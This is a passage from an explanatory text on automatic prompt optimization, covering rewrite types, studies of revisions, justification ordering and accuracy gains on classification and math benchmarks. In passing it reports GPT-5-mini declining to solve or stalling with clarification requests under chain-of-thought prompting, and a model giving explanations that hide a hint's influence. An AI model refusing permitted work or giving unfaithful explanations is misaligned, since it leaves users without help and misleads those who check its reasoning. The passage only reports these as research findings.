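The last category is a *change of meaning*, which can be hard to notice. Pryzant and colleagues began with the question "Is the following text hate speech?" A method that only paraphrased it produced "Is the text that follows offensive?" A crude insult can be offensive without being hate speech, so the second prompt could lead to wrong labels even if the model followed it perfectly.

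### The shop's prompt

The shop's longer prompt contains most of these kinds of change. For the others, the table gives an invented sentence that a rewriter might have added.

| Kind of change | In the shop's rewrite |
|---|---|
| Clearer task statement | "A review is positive if the writer would recommend the product" |
| Output format | "in the form 'Label: positive' or 'Label: negative'" |
| Step-by-step instructions | Absent; could be "First list the good points, then the faults." |
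| Justification requirement | "Explain your decision" |
| Other meta-instruction | Absent; could be "Make sure to read the whole review." |
| Warning about errors | "even if it mentions faults" |
| Worked example | Absent; could be "Slow to boil, but I would buy it again. Label: negative" |
| Brevity instruction | "in one or two sentences" |
| Change of meaning | The definition based on recommendation, if the staff labelled reviews by stars |

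The opening role of experienced analyst fits none of these categories. Lesort and colleagues count such roles separately, as *persona framing*.

### Several changes at once

A single rewrite usually makes many changes. Mitra and Mahmud divided each prompt into five sections, and the first rewrite changed 4.3 of them on average. The rewrite of the hearsay prompt changed three sections. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model, seven of the 49 test answers went from wrong to right and six went from right to wrong. Accuracy alone shows only the net gain of one answer, and even the full list of changed answers can't show which edit caused each change.

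Rewriters sometimes delete text too. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), an optimizer started from the same grammar-correction prompt for several target models. For GPT-4.1-mini, it removed a long classification of errors, added two narrow rules and shortened the prompt from 1,122 to 920 tokens (words or parts of words). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it kept all 25 error categories and added rules on punctuation.

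An addition can also conflict with an instruction that remains in the prompt. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) started with prompts that told Claude Haiku 4.5 to return only a JSON object and to meet other requirements, such as a maximum answer length. The optimized prompts kept the key phrases of these requirements in 61 of 63 cases, but they often led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, 14% to 47% of responses, depending on the optimizer, reached the 200-token limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens eliminated this problem.

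### A study of individual revisions

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) compares consecutive prompts in the records of three optimizers to see which changes go with higher or lower accuracy. The main analysis covers 2,095 pairs from MIPROv2, which Gong and Wen ran in DSPy, a programming framework for language models. Another 17,708 pairs come from TextGrad and GEPA. The study used five target models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) and eleven benchmarks in five groups.

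| Group | Benchmarks | Average starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | CommonsenseQA, causal judgement, disambiguation | 70% |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MultiArith | 97% |
| Logic | Boolean expressions, coin flip | 81% |
| Sequential | Last letters, ListOps | 75% |
| Multi-hop (combining several facts) | StrategyQA, date understanding | 75% |

For each pair, Gong and Wen calculated the accuracy of the later prompt minus that of the earlier one. They then described the change in the text in three ways:

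- GPT-4o rated every prompt from 1 to 10 on twelve features. These were clarity, engagement, politeness, the task's own complexity, extraneous material, encouragement of effortful thinking, stated objectives, self-monitoring, worked examples, logical structure, coherence of context, and acknowledgement of uncertainty.
- A program calculated text statistics, such as the number of words and the frequency of words about reasoning.
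- Another program searched inserted passages for phrase patterns. "Make sure to", "ensure" and "do not" marked a meta-instruction, and "concisely", "briefly", "simple" and "avoid" marked an instruction to be brief or simple. Two further patterns covered step-by-step reasoning and numbered steps.

### How the weighting works

Comparing revisions that added a meta-instruction with all the others could be misleading. If the optimizer added meta-instructions mainly to long prompts, for example, any difference in accuracy might be due to the length of those prompts. Gong and Wen therefore used *propensity weighting*. They first estimated e, the probability that a revision would add a given feature, from what they knew about the prompt before the revision. This included its length, number of examples, target model, dataset and headroom, which here means the gap between starting accuracy and 100%.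 If P is the overall proportion of revisions that add the feature, the weights are

P/e for revisions that add it, and (1 − P)/(1 − e) for the others.

Suppose there are 100 revisions of short prompts, of which 20 add a meta-instruction, and 100 revisions of long prompts, of which 60 do. P is 80/200 = 0.4. Each of the 20 revisions has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each of the 60 has a weight of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so each set counts as 40. Among revisions without a meta-instruction, the 80 for short prompts each have a weight of 0.75 and the 40 for long prompts each have a weight of 1.5, so each set counts as 60. Short and long prompts now count equally within each group, so differences between them can no longer distort the comparison.

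The method balances only the factors the researchers measured. Gong and Wen point out that an optimizer may add meta-instructions because earlier prompts have failed, in which case accuracy might have fallen whatever it added. They therefore present their results as associations, without claiming that the added text caused the changes in accuracy.

### Four associations

Testing many combinations of features and task groups produces some apparent findings by chance. Gong and Wen report 60 tests of GPT-4o's ratings, of which about three would pass the usual 5% significance level even if no association existed. Eleven passed. They then used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among those accepted. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with 0.05 × i/60. Only two results remained significant after this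 correction. A separate correction for the phrase patterns left two more.

| Added text | Task group | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-instructions | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Brevity or simplicity instructions | Logic | −8.3 points |
| More extraneous material | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| More prompting to self-monitor | Sequential | +6.2 points |

The figures compare revisions with each other. In mathematics, the average change in accuracy was 10.3 points lower for revisions that added a meta-instruction than for those that did not. This doesn't mean that accuracy fell 10.3 points below the baseline prompt's.

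Gong and Wen give two inserted meta-instructions as representative examples, and both are requests to explain the solution. One begins "Make sure to articulate the reasoning process clearly". They do not report how many such requests were inserted, so the mathematics result cannot be attributed to them alone. One of the researchers checked 50 passages and found that at least 90% were genuine meta-instructions.

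The result for logic is the most consistent across datasets. Instructions to be brief or simple were associated with a difference of −9.9 points on Boolean expressions, which combine true and false statements, and −7.1 points on coin flip, where the model tracks which side of a coin is up. Gong and Wen suggest that these instructions suppress useful written reasoning. However, the pattern used to identify them includes the word "avoid", so it could also match a warning such as "avoid arithmetic errors".

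### Weaknesses in the evidence

The mathematics result comes mostly from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. Before weighting, the difference was −27.7 points on MultiArith, based on 64 revisions with meta-instructions, and −1.9 points on GSM8K, based on 14. Average accuracy in mathematics also started near 97%, so it could rise by only about 3 points but fall much further. Gong and Wen found little relation between headroom and accuracy change across all the tasks, but this does not rule out a ceiling effect in mathematics.

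Such a large drop on simple arithmetic may also have little to do with calculation. An added explanation could push the answer past a length limit, as in Han and Kim's experiment, or make the answer harder for a program to find. Gong and Wen's accuracy figures do not separate such failures from wrong answers.

Both sequential results appear to rest on a single dataset, last letters, in which the model joins the final letters of several words. Gong and Wen list two sequential datasets, last letters and ListOps, and state in their conclusion that every association involves at least two datasets, but all the sequential revisions in their detailed results come from last letters. They usually test robustness by leaving out one dataset at a time, which is impossible for a group with only one.

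The paper's revision counts are also inconsistent. The counts for last letters, Boolean expressions and coin flip add up to 2,088 of the 2,095 pairs, which leaves seven for the other eight benchmarks, but the paper reports 78 revisions with meta-instructions in mathematics alone.

The ratings of extraneous material are also doubtful. Gong and Wen use word count as a rough check on them, but the two measures had opposite associations with accuracy on sequential tasks. The change in accuracy was 9.7 points better with a higher word count and 6.0 points worse with more extraneous material. Only 7 of 19 expected correlations between GPT-4o's ratings and the text statistics held. The self-monitoring ratings have better support because they correlated strongly with the frequency of related words. Words about reasoning were also associated with better results on sequential tasks.

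Here too, a single rewrite can make several kinds of changes at once. In 24% of pairs, the inserted text matched both the meta-instruction and the step-by-step reasoning patterns. With MIPROv2, the later prompt may not be an edit of the earlier one, because the optimizer chooses among instructions and examples it has already prepared. The weighting accounts for differences between the earlier prompts, but it can't separate changes made together.

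The 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA offer only partial support. Gong and Wen used them to check the text statistics but did not repeat the full weighting or the phrase-pattern tests. Words about reasoning were again associated with better results on sequential tasks, with a difference of 3.9 points.

Gong and Wen also ran a small experiment in which they changed the prompt themselves, asking Qwen2-VL-7B to reason in steps and mark its final answer. Accuracy on 25 GSM8K questions rose from 28% to 60%, so the association in mathematics is no reason to think that written reasoning generally harms arithmetic. But this experiment also changed more than one thing at once, and the answer marker may account for part of the gain.

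### What the chess prompts contain

Lesort and colleagues analysed finished prompts instead of individual revisions. They tested six optimizers on eight target models, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the rewriter where an optimizer needed one. The baseline instruction was a 55-character sentence asking for the best chess move. For each target model, they took the three prompts from its most successful optimizer and counted the characters devoted to output format, chess guidance, examples and persona framing. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sorted the instructions into these categories, and worked examples stored separately automatically counted as examples.

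The contents of the rewritten prompts depended strongly on the optimizer. GEPA's prompts contained long chess instructions, formatting rules and a role for the model. The best GEPA prompts for four of the models averaged 2,109 to 3,626 characters. SIMBA, an optimizer that derives rules and examples from successful and unsuccessful attempts, produced shorter prompts that were mainly examples and chess guidance.

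The largest accuracy gain in the study came from SIMBA's prompts for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which averaged only 930 characters. About 78% of this text was examples and 22% was chess guidance, with no added formatting rules or role. One of the three prompts contained only the original sentence and three solved positions. Examples make up a large share of the characters because each one lists the position and all the legal moves.

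In 21 of the 141 optimization runs, the prompt did not change at all.

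## Does asking the model to justify its answer help?

Rewriters add requests for justification to prompts for many kinds of task. TAPR's prompt for GSM8K, for example, asks for "justifications for each step". However, Gong and Wen associated added meta-instructions with lower mathematics scores. Whether asking for a justification helps depends partly on where the justification goes.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. A justification can therefore affect the answer only if the model writes it first.

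Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, express this with conditional probabilities. Let x be the prompt with its question, z the explanation and y the answer. The two orders are then

- explanation first: draw z from p(z | x), then y from p(y | x, z)
- answer first: draw y from p(y | x), then z from p(z | x, y).

With the answer first, y does not depend on z.

### Both orders on a shop review

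The shop's longer prompt asks for an explanation and then a label. Take the review "Slow to boil, but I would buy it again". An invented response in that order is:

> The writer finds the kettle slow but would buy it again, which amounts to a recommendation. Label: positive

With the order reversed, the model might write:

> Label: negative. The writer complains that the kettle is slow to boil.

The explanation-first response already contains the word "recommendation" when it reaches the label, which makes "positive" very likely. In the label-first response, the explanation only supports a label already given. The explanation-first response is still the wrong one, because it follows the prompt's definition instead of the staff's star-rating rule.

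Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. Llama 3.1 8B was asked how much water there is in 9 litres of a drink that is two-thirds water plus 15 litres of one that is three-fifths water. The answer is 6 + 9 = 15 litres. The model began with "16 liters", calculated 15, then continued reasoning and returned to 16. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the weakness, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

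*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) measures how much the order of answer and explanation changes the answers. In an experiment on affordable housing, three models faced the same choices under three conditions: giving no explanation, explaining afterwards, and explaining beforehand. The table shows how often the choices made with an explanation matched those made without one.

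| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |

Every model changed more answers when it explained before choosing than when it explained afterward, though the figures do not show whether the changes were improvements. Phi-4's choices differed in about a fifth of cases even when it chose first, possibly because the request for an explanation is part of the prompt and can affect the answer even if the explanation comes too late to do so.

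### Chain-of-thought prompting

Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer is called *chain-of-thought prompting*. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 with worked examples that included the steps. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), such a short prompt is enough because a model given a request such as "Please explain the answer with the reasoning" is likely to begin with "Let's break down the problem step by step", and then to continue with a series of steps. Models in 2022 tended to give the final answer immediately, so asking for steps could help a lot.

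*To CoT or not to CoT?* combines results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting helped greatly in mathematics and logic and much less on other tasks. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, accuracy was almost the same with and without the prompting unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division, with some exceptions. Its figures are averages over GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral 7B, none of which reasons before replying unless prompted to.

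| Task | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 24.6% | 80.9% | +56.3 |
| Boolean expressions | 51.6% | 80.6% | +29.0 |
| Picking the sarcastic sentence | 56.6% | 75.2% | +18.6 |
| Causal judgement | 58.7% | 64.8% | +6.1 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 76.0% | 75.6% | −0.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 59.3% | 59.1% | −0.2 |

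The size of the gain also depends on the baseline prompt. Pushkin and colleagues' baseline on GSM8K was just the question, so a model could still write out steps without being asked. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised Llama 3.1 8B from 67.3% to 81.4%. Mathstral 7B, a model trained for mathematics, gained only 2.3 points (83.8% to 86.1%), as did Qwen2.5 7B (88.6% to 90.9%). With about 1,300 test questions, the standard error of these two smaller gains is 1.2 to 1.4 points if the scores with and without the added sentence are treated as independent, so the gains could be partly chance.

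Worked solutions from the dataset lowered the accuracy of the two stronger models. Mathstral reached at most 74.2% and Qwen2.5 at most 87.6%, both below their scores with the bare question. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style and format of the examples distracted the models from the problem. An optimizer that adds human-written solutions to a prompt could therefore lower accuracy on a task the model already handles well.

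### Models that reason before they reply

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had trained its o1 models to produce a long chain of reasoning before replying. According to *Exstill* (2026), every frontier model now reasons this way. The reasoning comes before the whole reply, even when the reply starts with the answer. If r is this reasoning and z is the explanation in the reply, the model draws the answer from p(y | x, r) when the answer comes first and from p(y | x, r, z) when the explanation comes first. The explanation can help only if it adds something that r lacks.

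These models still answer much more accurately when they reason. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5 scored 14.6% on FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions, with reasoning at the minimum setting and 64.9% with reasoning on. This setting now provides most of the benefit that once came from requiring a justification. If a developer turns reasoning off to save money, asking for a justification may become useful again.

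OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* says that telling its reasoning models to "explain your reasoning" is "unnecessary", and warns that "think step by step" can sometimes make results worse. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters".

Asking reasoning models to justify their answers has inconsistent effects. On a planning task in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-5-Thinking but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examines choices between risky options. Four of its seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, made largely the same choices when asked for an explanation. Two others changed their choices only when they had to give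 a full mathematical explanation. These results show which options the models chose, not how accurate they were in the usual sense.

### Han and Kim's preregistered study

The optimized prompts mentioned earlier, which led Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before writing its JSON, come from a study by Han and Kim. They ran the optimizers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the rewriter, on HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable) and IFEval (a test of whether a model follows instructions). Each optimizer ran three times on each task and could change only the instructions, not add worked examples.

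For the two question-answering tasks, the baseline prompt told the model to return only a JSON object, to write "UNANSWERABLE" if the text did not contain the answer, and to keep answers to 20 words. On HotpotQA, the model also had to cite the passages it used. The optimizers' score counted only correct answers. Han and Kim wanted to know whether the model would comply less with the other requirements, and they recorded their hypotheses and statistical tests in their code repository before the main runs.

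| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| With each optimizer, new violations of at least one unscored requirement would outnumber repaired ones | Supported for all three, with large effects only on HotpotQA |
| New violations would be more common than between two runs of the same prompt | Supported in all 36 comparisons on HotpotQA, but in 4 of 27 on SQuAD 2.0 and 6 of 81 on IFEval |
| A safeguard would at least halve new violations and cost at most one point on the target score | Not supported |
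| Violations would be concentrated where a requirement had disappeared from the prompt (exploratory) | The reverse: 27 of the 61 requirements still in the prompt had more violations |

On HotpotQA, citation violations rose by a net 10.7 points with TextGrad, 22.3 with GEPA and 41.6 with MIPROv2, but 98.4% of the new violations came from responses that reached the 200-token limit while still reasoning. These responses contained no readable JSON, and Han and Kim's rules counted every content requirement as violated in such cases.

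Han and Kim then tested the same HotpotQA prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Exact match in the table covers only answerable questions.

| HotpotQA | Baseline | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200-token limit | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| No readable answer, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Exact match, 1,024-token limit | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
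| No readable answer, 1,024-token limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning before the JSON, 1,024-token limit | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

With a higher output limit, the apparent damage to citations, answer length and "UNANSWERABLE" responses almost disappeared. MIPROv2 also went from last to first among the optimizers, so their ranking depended on that limit.

With Han and Kim's optimized prompts, exact match on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 35.0% to between 72.0% and 78.0%. The study does not show that reasoning caused the gain, because it did not test reasoning on its own and the optimized prompts differed from the baseline in other ways. SQuAD 2.0 answers are usually short phrases from the passage, so part of the gain may come from wording that matches the reference more closely. IFEval scores hardly changed, but they started at 90.8%. A direct test would compare two prompts that differ only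 in whether they ask for reasoning.

### Format, cost and two safeguards

Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, responses to the optimized prompts often violated the instruction to return only JSON. At the lower limit, more than 90% of HotpotQA responses to the baseline prompt violated it too, but mostly by putting formatting marks around the object, which a program can easily remove. A paragraph of reasoning before the object is harder to handle, because the program has to search for the JSON and will fail if it accepts nothing else.

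*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) similarly reports that, on questions about spatial relations, a reasoning prompt reduced the share of responses that were valid JSON for 11 of 13 models. For Mistral 7B, the share fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. But the same kind of prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at one level of difficulty from 10.2% to 42.7%.

Reasoning also makes responses longer. In Han and Kim's test with the higher limit, 90% of baseline responses had 85 tokens or fewer. With the optimized prompts, the 90th percentile was 235 to 355 tokens. Providers charge for output by the token, including any reasoning before the reply. The shop would pay for an explanation of every review, and if it had set a tight output limit to save money, some responses would end before the label.

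One of the two safeguards Han and Kim tried, the *selection gate*, retested the three best prompts from each run and rejected any that increased net violations of an unscored requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 candidates and returned the baseline prompt every time, which eliminated the whole gain. The rule was so strict that the baseline prompt failed it in three runs when retested. On SQuAD 2.0 the gate accepted an optimized prompt in five of nine runs.

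The *in-loop gate* acted during the search, scoring any response that broke a requirement as zero and giving the rewriter feedback on what had gone wrong. With GEPA on HotpotQA, strictly valid JSON rose from 19.2% to 73.7% of responses, while exact match fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. With TextGrad, valid JSON rose from 63.6% to 78.4% and exact match fell from 51.7% to 37.7%. MIPROv2 returned the baseline prompt in all six runs on the question-answering tasks. The extra tokens did not make up the difference. At 1,024 tokens, GEPA's prompts reached 54.9% with the gate and 62.2% without it.

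A developer who controls the receiving program may find it simpler to raise the limit and accept text before the JSON. Han and Kim recommend reporting accuracy along with how many responses are cut off or unreadable. Their results come from a single target model and small searches of one to ten prompts per run.

### Plain classification

Sorting a review into positive or negative takes few steps, so written reasoning may add little. Guo, Zhang and Qin tested this on SST-2, a set of 872 short film-review passages with the same two labels as the shop's reviews. Adding "Let's think step by step" changed accuracy by −1.5 to +0.7 points across nine models, and five got worse. At about 93% accuracy the standard error is 0.9 points, so most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The reasoning roughly doubled the token count for GPT-5.2 and multiplied it by about 20 for Gemma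 3 4B.

The changes were much larger for sarcasm, and they went in both directions. On a set of 1,400 tweets, Qwen3-8B rose from 32.1% to 58.6% and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.5% to 56.2%. A score of 32.1% on a task with two labels is worse than guessing, which suggests that Qwen3-8B strongly favoured the wrong label. Reasoning may have done more to change which label the models favoured than to improve their ability to recognise sarcasm.

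Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested seven models with built-in reasoning on and off. The prompt asked for a JSON object with the label before the explanation, so the explanation could not affect the label, but built-in reasoning could. On film reviews with two labels, reasoning changed F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by −0.9 to +2.1 points, and responses took 2.5 to 12 times as long. With 27 emotions to choose from, reasoning helped six of the seven models, by up to 16 points. The datasets differ in more than the number of labels, but telling disappointment from sadness plausibly takes more thought than recognising a favourable review.

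Huang and Wang also read the models' outputs and found that, on clearly favourable reviews, the reasoning often mentioned a minor fault, such as a weak subplot. Occasionally this reversed the label. More recently, *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) found that setting Gemini 3 Flash to low reasoning effort changed accuracy by less than one point on three classification tasks, including film reviews.

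Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, compared the orders directly on financial news sentences labelled positive, negative or neutral. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, on the 2,262 sentences where all the human annotators agreed on the label.

| Model | Label only | Short explanation, then label | Long explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
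|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.895 | 0.841 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.890 | 0.776 | 0.799 | 0.830 |
| o3-mini (reasons by default) | 0.797 | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.825 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored highest when they gave no explanation. Their scores were lower even when the explanation came after the label, which again suggests that the request itself affects the answer. Some of the lost points reflect disagreement over the labelling standard. Annotators generally labelled a 1% rise in sales as positive, while longer reasoning sometimes led to the conclusion that such a small rise meant little. Vamvourellis and Mehta consider that conclusion economically sound, but it counts as an error.

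Asking for a justification can help with classification when the model first has to find the relevant text. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), models had to support their labels with evidence from a document. This raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 and 5.0 points on two datasets and made little difference on three others. The gains seemed larger for longer documents. Where the order of label and evidence made a difference for GPT-4, giving the label first was mostly better.

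### Explanations for human readers

A shop might want explanations even if they don't improve accuracy. An employee checking a disputed label can see which words in the review the explanation cites, and may notice that the prompt's definition differs from the staff's rule.

A convincing explanation may not describe what produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tests this with hints such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." A small Qwen3 model's answer matched the suggested one 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. With the hint, most responses still looked like reasoning but contained no step that made a substantial difference to the answer, not even one that mentioned the hint.

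If the explanation is only for readers, the label can come first, so that a length limit is less likely to cut it off. The shop should still measure accuracy with and without the request for an explanation, since the request may change the labels. It could also use the label-only prompt for most reviews and ask for explanations only for those an employee will check.

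## Do rewritten prompts raise accuracy on classification and mathematics?

Rewriting a prompt can raise accuracy on both classification and mathematics, but how much depends heavily on the baseline prompt. In classification, gains are largest when the baseline prompt omits a labelling rule or does not reliably produce a usable label. In mathematics, current models already solve nearly all school problems, and recent gains are mostly for small models on competition problems.

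### Early results

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi in 2023 on four classification tasks: detecting jailbreaks, hate speech, lies in political statements, and sarcasm in Arabic tweets. The target model was an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Engineers had written the baseline prompts in one quick pass. The sarcasm prompt contained the question "Is this tweet sarcastic?", the answer format, and two labelled examples. With 50 development and 150 test examples per task, ProTeGi's prompts had an F1 score 15.3% higher on average than the baseline prompts.

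Much of this improvement did not need written criticism of errors. A search that only paraphrased the prompt and selected among the paraphrases came within 3.9% of ProTeGi. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the best test score among the prompts left at the end of a search.

In the same year, Yang and colleagues reported that OPRO, using about 260 training questions, raised accuracy on GSM8K by 8.4 points. On the 1,319 test questions, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 80.2% with OPRO's sentence, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 34.0% with no sentence. This version of PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, so Yang and colleagues put the sentence at the start of the model's answer for it to continue.

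A second target model, text-bison, gained less. Its best rewrite scored 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step." A much longer prompt written by GPT-4 scored 62.7%. Here too, the published figures are for the instruction with the highest test accuracy.

OPRO was less reliable with Meta's Llama 2 models. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) used the same test questions and again compared OPRO's prompts with "Let's think step by step". OPRO's prompts raised accuracy from 24.3% to 29.8% for the 7B model, but lowered it from 32.8% to 31.2% for the 13B model and from 39.4% to 28.0% for the 70B model. OPRO's prompt for the 70B model was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with arithmetic. The same model reached 48.7% when given two worked examples followed by "Let's think step by step".

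These target models were all weak by today's standards, and the baseline prompts were a sentence or two long. A model that solves a third of school problems without a hint can gain far more from one than a model that already solves nearly all of them.

### Classification with a clear baseline prompt

Krazius and colleagues started from baseline prompts that already specified the permitted answers. The Navigate prompt, for example, told the model to reply only with "True" or "False". GPT-4o-mini both rewrote the prompts and answered the test questions. The researchers also tried keeping the original instructions and adding labelled examples, either a fixed set of 100 to 300 or the five most similar to each question. Each range in the table covers results with 100, 200 and 300 labelled examples, and every task had 200 test questions.

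| Task | Baseline | Rewritten instructions | Fixed examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming logical fallacies | 78.0% | 75.0–77.5% | 80.0–85.0% | 79.0–85.5% |
| Fact checking | 80.5% | 79.5–81.5% | 81.5–86.5% | 84.5–86.5% |
| Yes/no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 90.0% | 87.5–89.5% | 88.0–88.5% | 87.5–89.5% |
| Navigate | 66.5% | 66.0–69.0% | 69.5–71.5% | 64.0–68.0% |
| Social situations (multiple choice) | 77.5% | 78.0–79.0% | 77.0–78.0% | 74.5–78.5% |
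| Elementary mathematics (multiple choice) | 54.5% | 51.5–56.0% | 58.5–62.5% | 60.5–66.0% |
| Average | 74.5% | 74.0–74.3% | 76.9–77.8% | 75.8–78.3% |

Rewriting the instructions made almost no difference on average. The largest change on any task was 3 points, or six answers out of 200, which is less than the standard error of about 4 points for a difference between two such scores, if they are independent. All six averages with added examples were above the baseline, but Krazius and colleagues did not test that difference, because they compared only the best configuration on each task with the runner-up. Their search was also short, with at most three rounds of revision.

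Mitra and Mahmud found similarly small changes on the hearsay task when GPT-5 rewrote the prompts. They used 50 labelled examples to search for a prompt and 49 to test it. With the rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini got one more test example right and GPT-4o-mini got one fewer, a change of about 2 percentage points each. On the 25 validation examples, the same rewrites had raised accuracy by 20 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 12 for GPT-4o-mini. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini got eight more of 393 questions right, with 31 answers going from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

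### Missing rules and unusable labels

Rewriting raises accuracy more when the baseline prompt lacks something the model needs. *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts from a one-line prompt that asks the model to choose exactly one label from a list. Its method, Error-Guided Optimization (ERGO), shows the rewriter batches of 20 training examples with the model's right and wrong answers. The rewriter identifies the labels the model confuses, writes rules to separate them, and revises both the instructions and the worked examples. Cui and colleagues tested ERGO on eight classification tasks, usually with 200 training, 100 validation and 500 test examples, and repeated every search five times.

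Average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 74.1% to 82.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 75.4% to 79.0% for Mistral Large 3. Gemma 3 27B's gain of 1.2 points was not statistically significant.

The gains were very uneven across tasks. Over all the models, the gain was 28.7 points on Ethos, a hate speech dataset, and 16.4 points on TREC, in which the model classifies questions by the type of answer they require. These two tasks account for nearly all of the total gain over the eight tasks, which was about 45 points, or an average of 5.7 per task.

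TREC's annotators put questions about companies and other organizations under "human beings", a convention that a model could hardly guess. The correct label for "What is the first personal computer company?" is therefore "human beings". In one run, the rewriter was given a single misclassified question about an electronics company and wrote a rule that sent all such questions to "human beings". The rule corrected more than 25 test answers. A rewriter with access to labelled errors could find the shop's convention of labelling three-star reviews as negative in the same way.

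Without such a convention, the shop should expect a much smaller gain in accuracy. Cui and colleagues compared six methods on short film reviews with two labels, and Sonnet 4.5 scored between 92.6% and 93.7% with all of them.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) also reports large gains, in a business application. The target model, GPT-4.1-mini, evaluated a customer-support system, and its verdicts counted as correct if they matched those of human specialists. On one yes/no criterion, accuracy rose from 68.9% with a handwritten prompt to 88.9% with an optimized one. However, always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.8%, which is better than the handwritten prompt. On another criterion, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 73.0%.

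Some gains come from getting the model to give a valid label. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested small models that had to send each query to the right subject area or reject it as out of scope. Some models rejected more than 99% of out-of-scope queries but often failed to give a valid label in the required format for in-scope queries. Better prompts mainly fixed this failure.

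In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), adding one piece of context to a prompt produced large gains in accuracy when classifying social science texts, but adding more sometimes lowered accuracy.

### Instructions or examples?

ERGO changes instructions and examples together, so we cannot attribute all of its gains to rewriting the instructions. Cui and colleagues also tested simpler methods with Sonnet 4.5 on the same eight tasks.

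| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | Nothing | 80.3% |
| APE | Instructions | 82.2% |
| GEPA | Instructions | 85.4% |
| 20 random labelled examples | Examples | 85.6% |
| ERGO | Instructions and examples | 85.6% |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and examples | 85.7% |

Twenty randomly chosen examples, with no search, did as well as the best optimizers. GEPA's rewritten instructions also matched them. APE's average was lower mostly because of Ethos, where it scored 63.4% and random examples scored 85.6%. Without Ethos, the gap between APE and random examples shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.7.

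Whether ERGO beats random examples depends on the task. ERGO reached 90.0% on TREC, compared with 87.8% for random examples, because one written rule covered many errors. Random examples did better on 20 Newsgroups (69.9% to 66.8%), where the model sorts messages into 20 overlapping topics and its errors follow no simple rule. A version of ERGO that changed only the examples averaged slightly higher than the full method, but it did badly on some tasks that needed a rule.

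Examples may have a clearer advantage over rewritten instructions for small models. In the query-routing experiments, Google's Gemma 4 E2B had an overall score of 94.2 with added examples and 89.9 with instructions rewritten by GEPA. Mistral 7B scored 90.9 with examples and 82.9 with rewritten instructions. However, examples make every prompt longer, and a router has to respond quickly.

### Rewriting with only 250 calls

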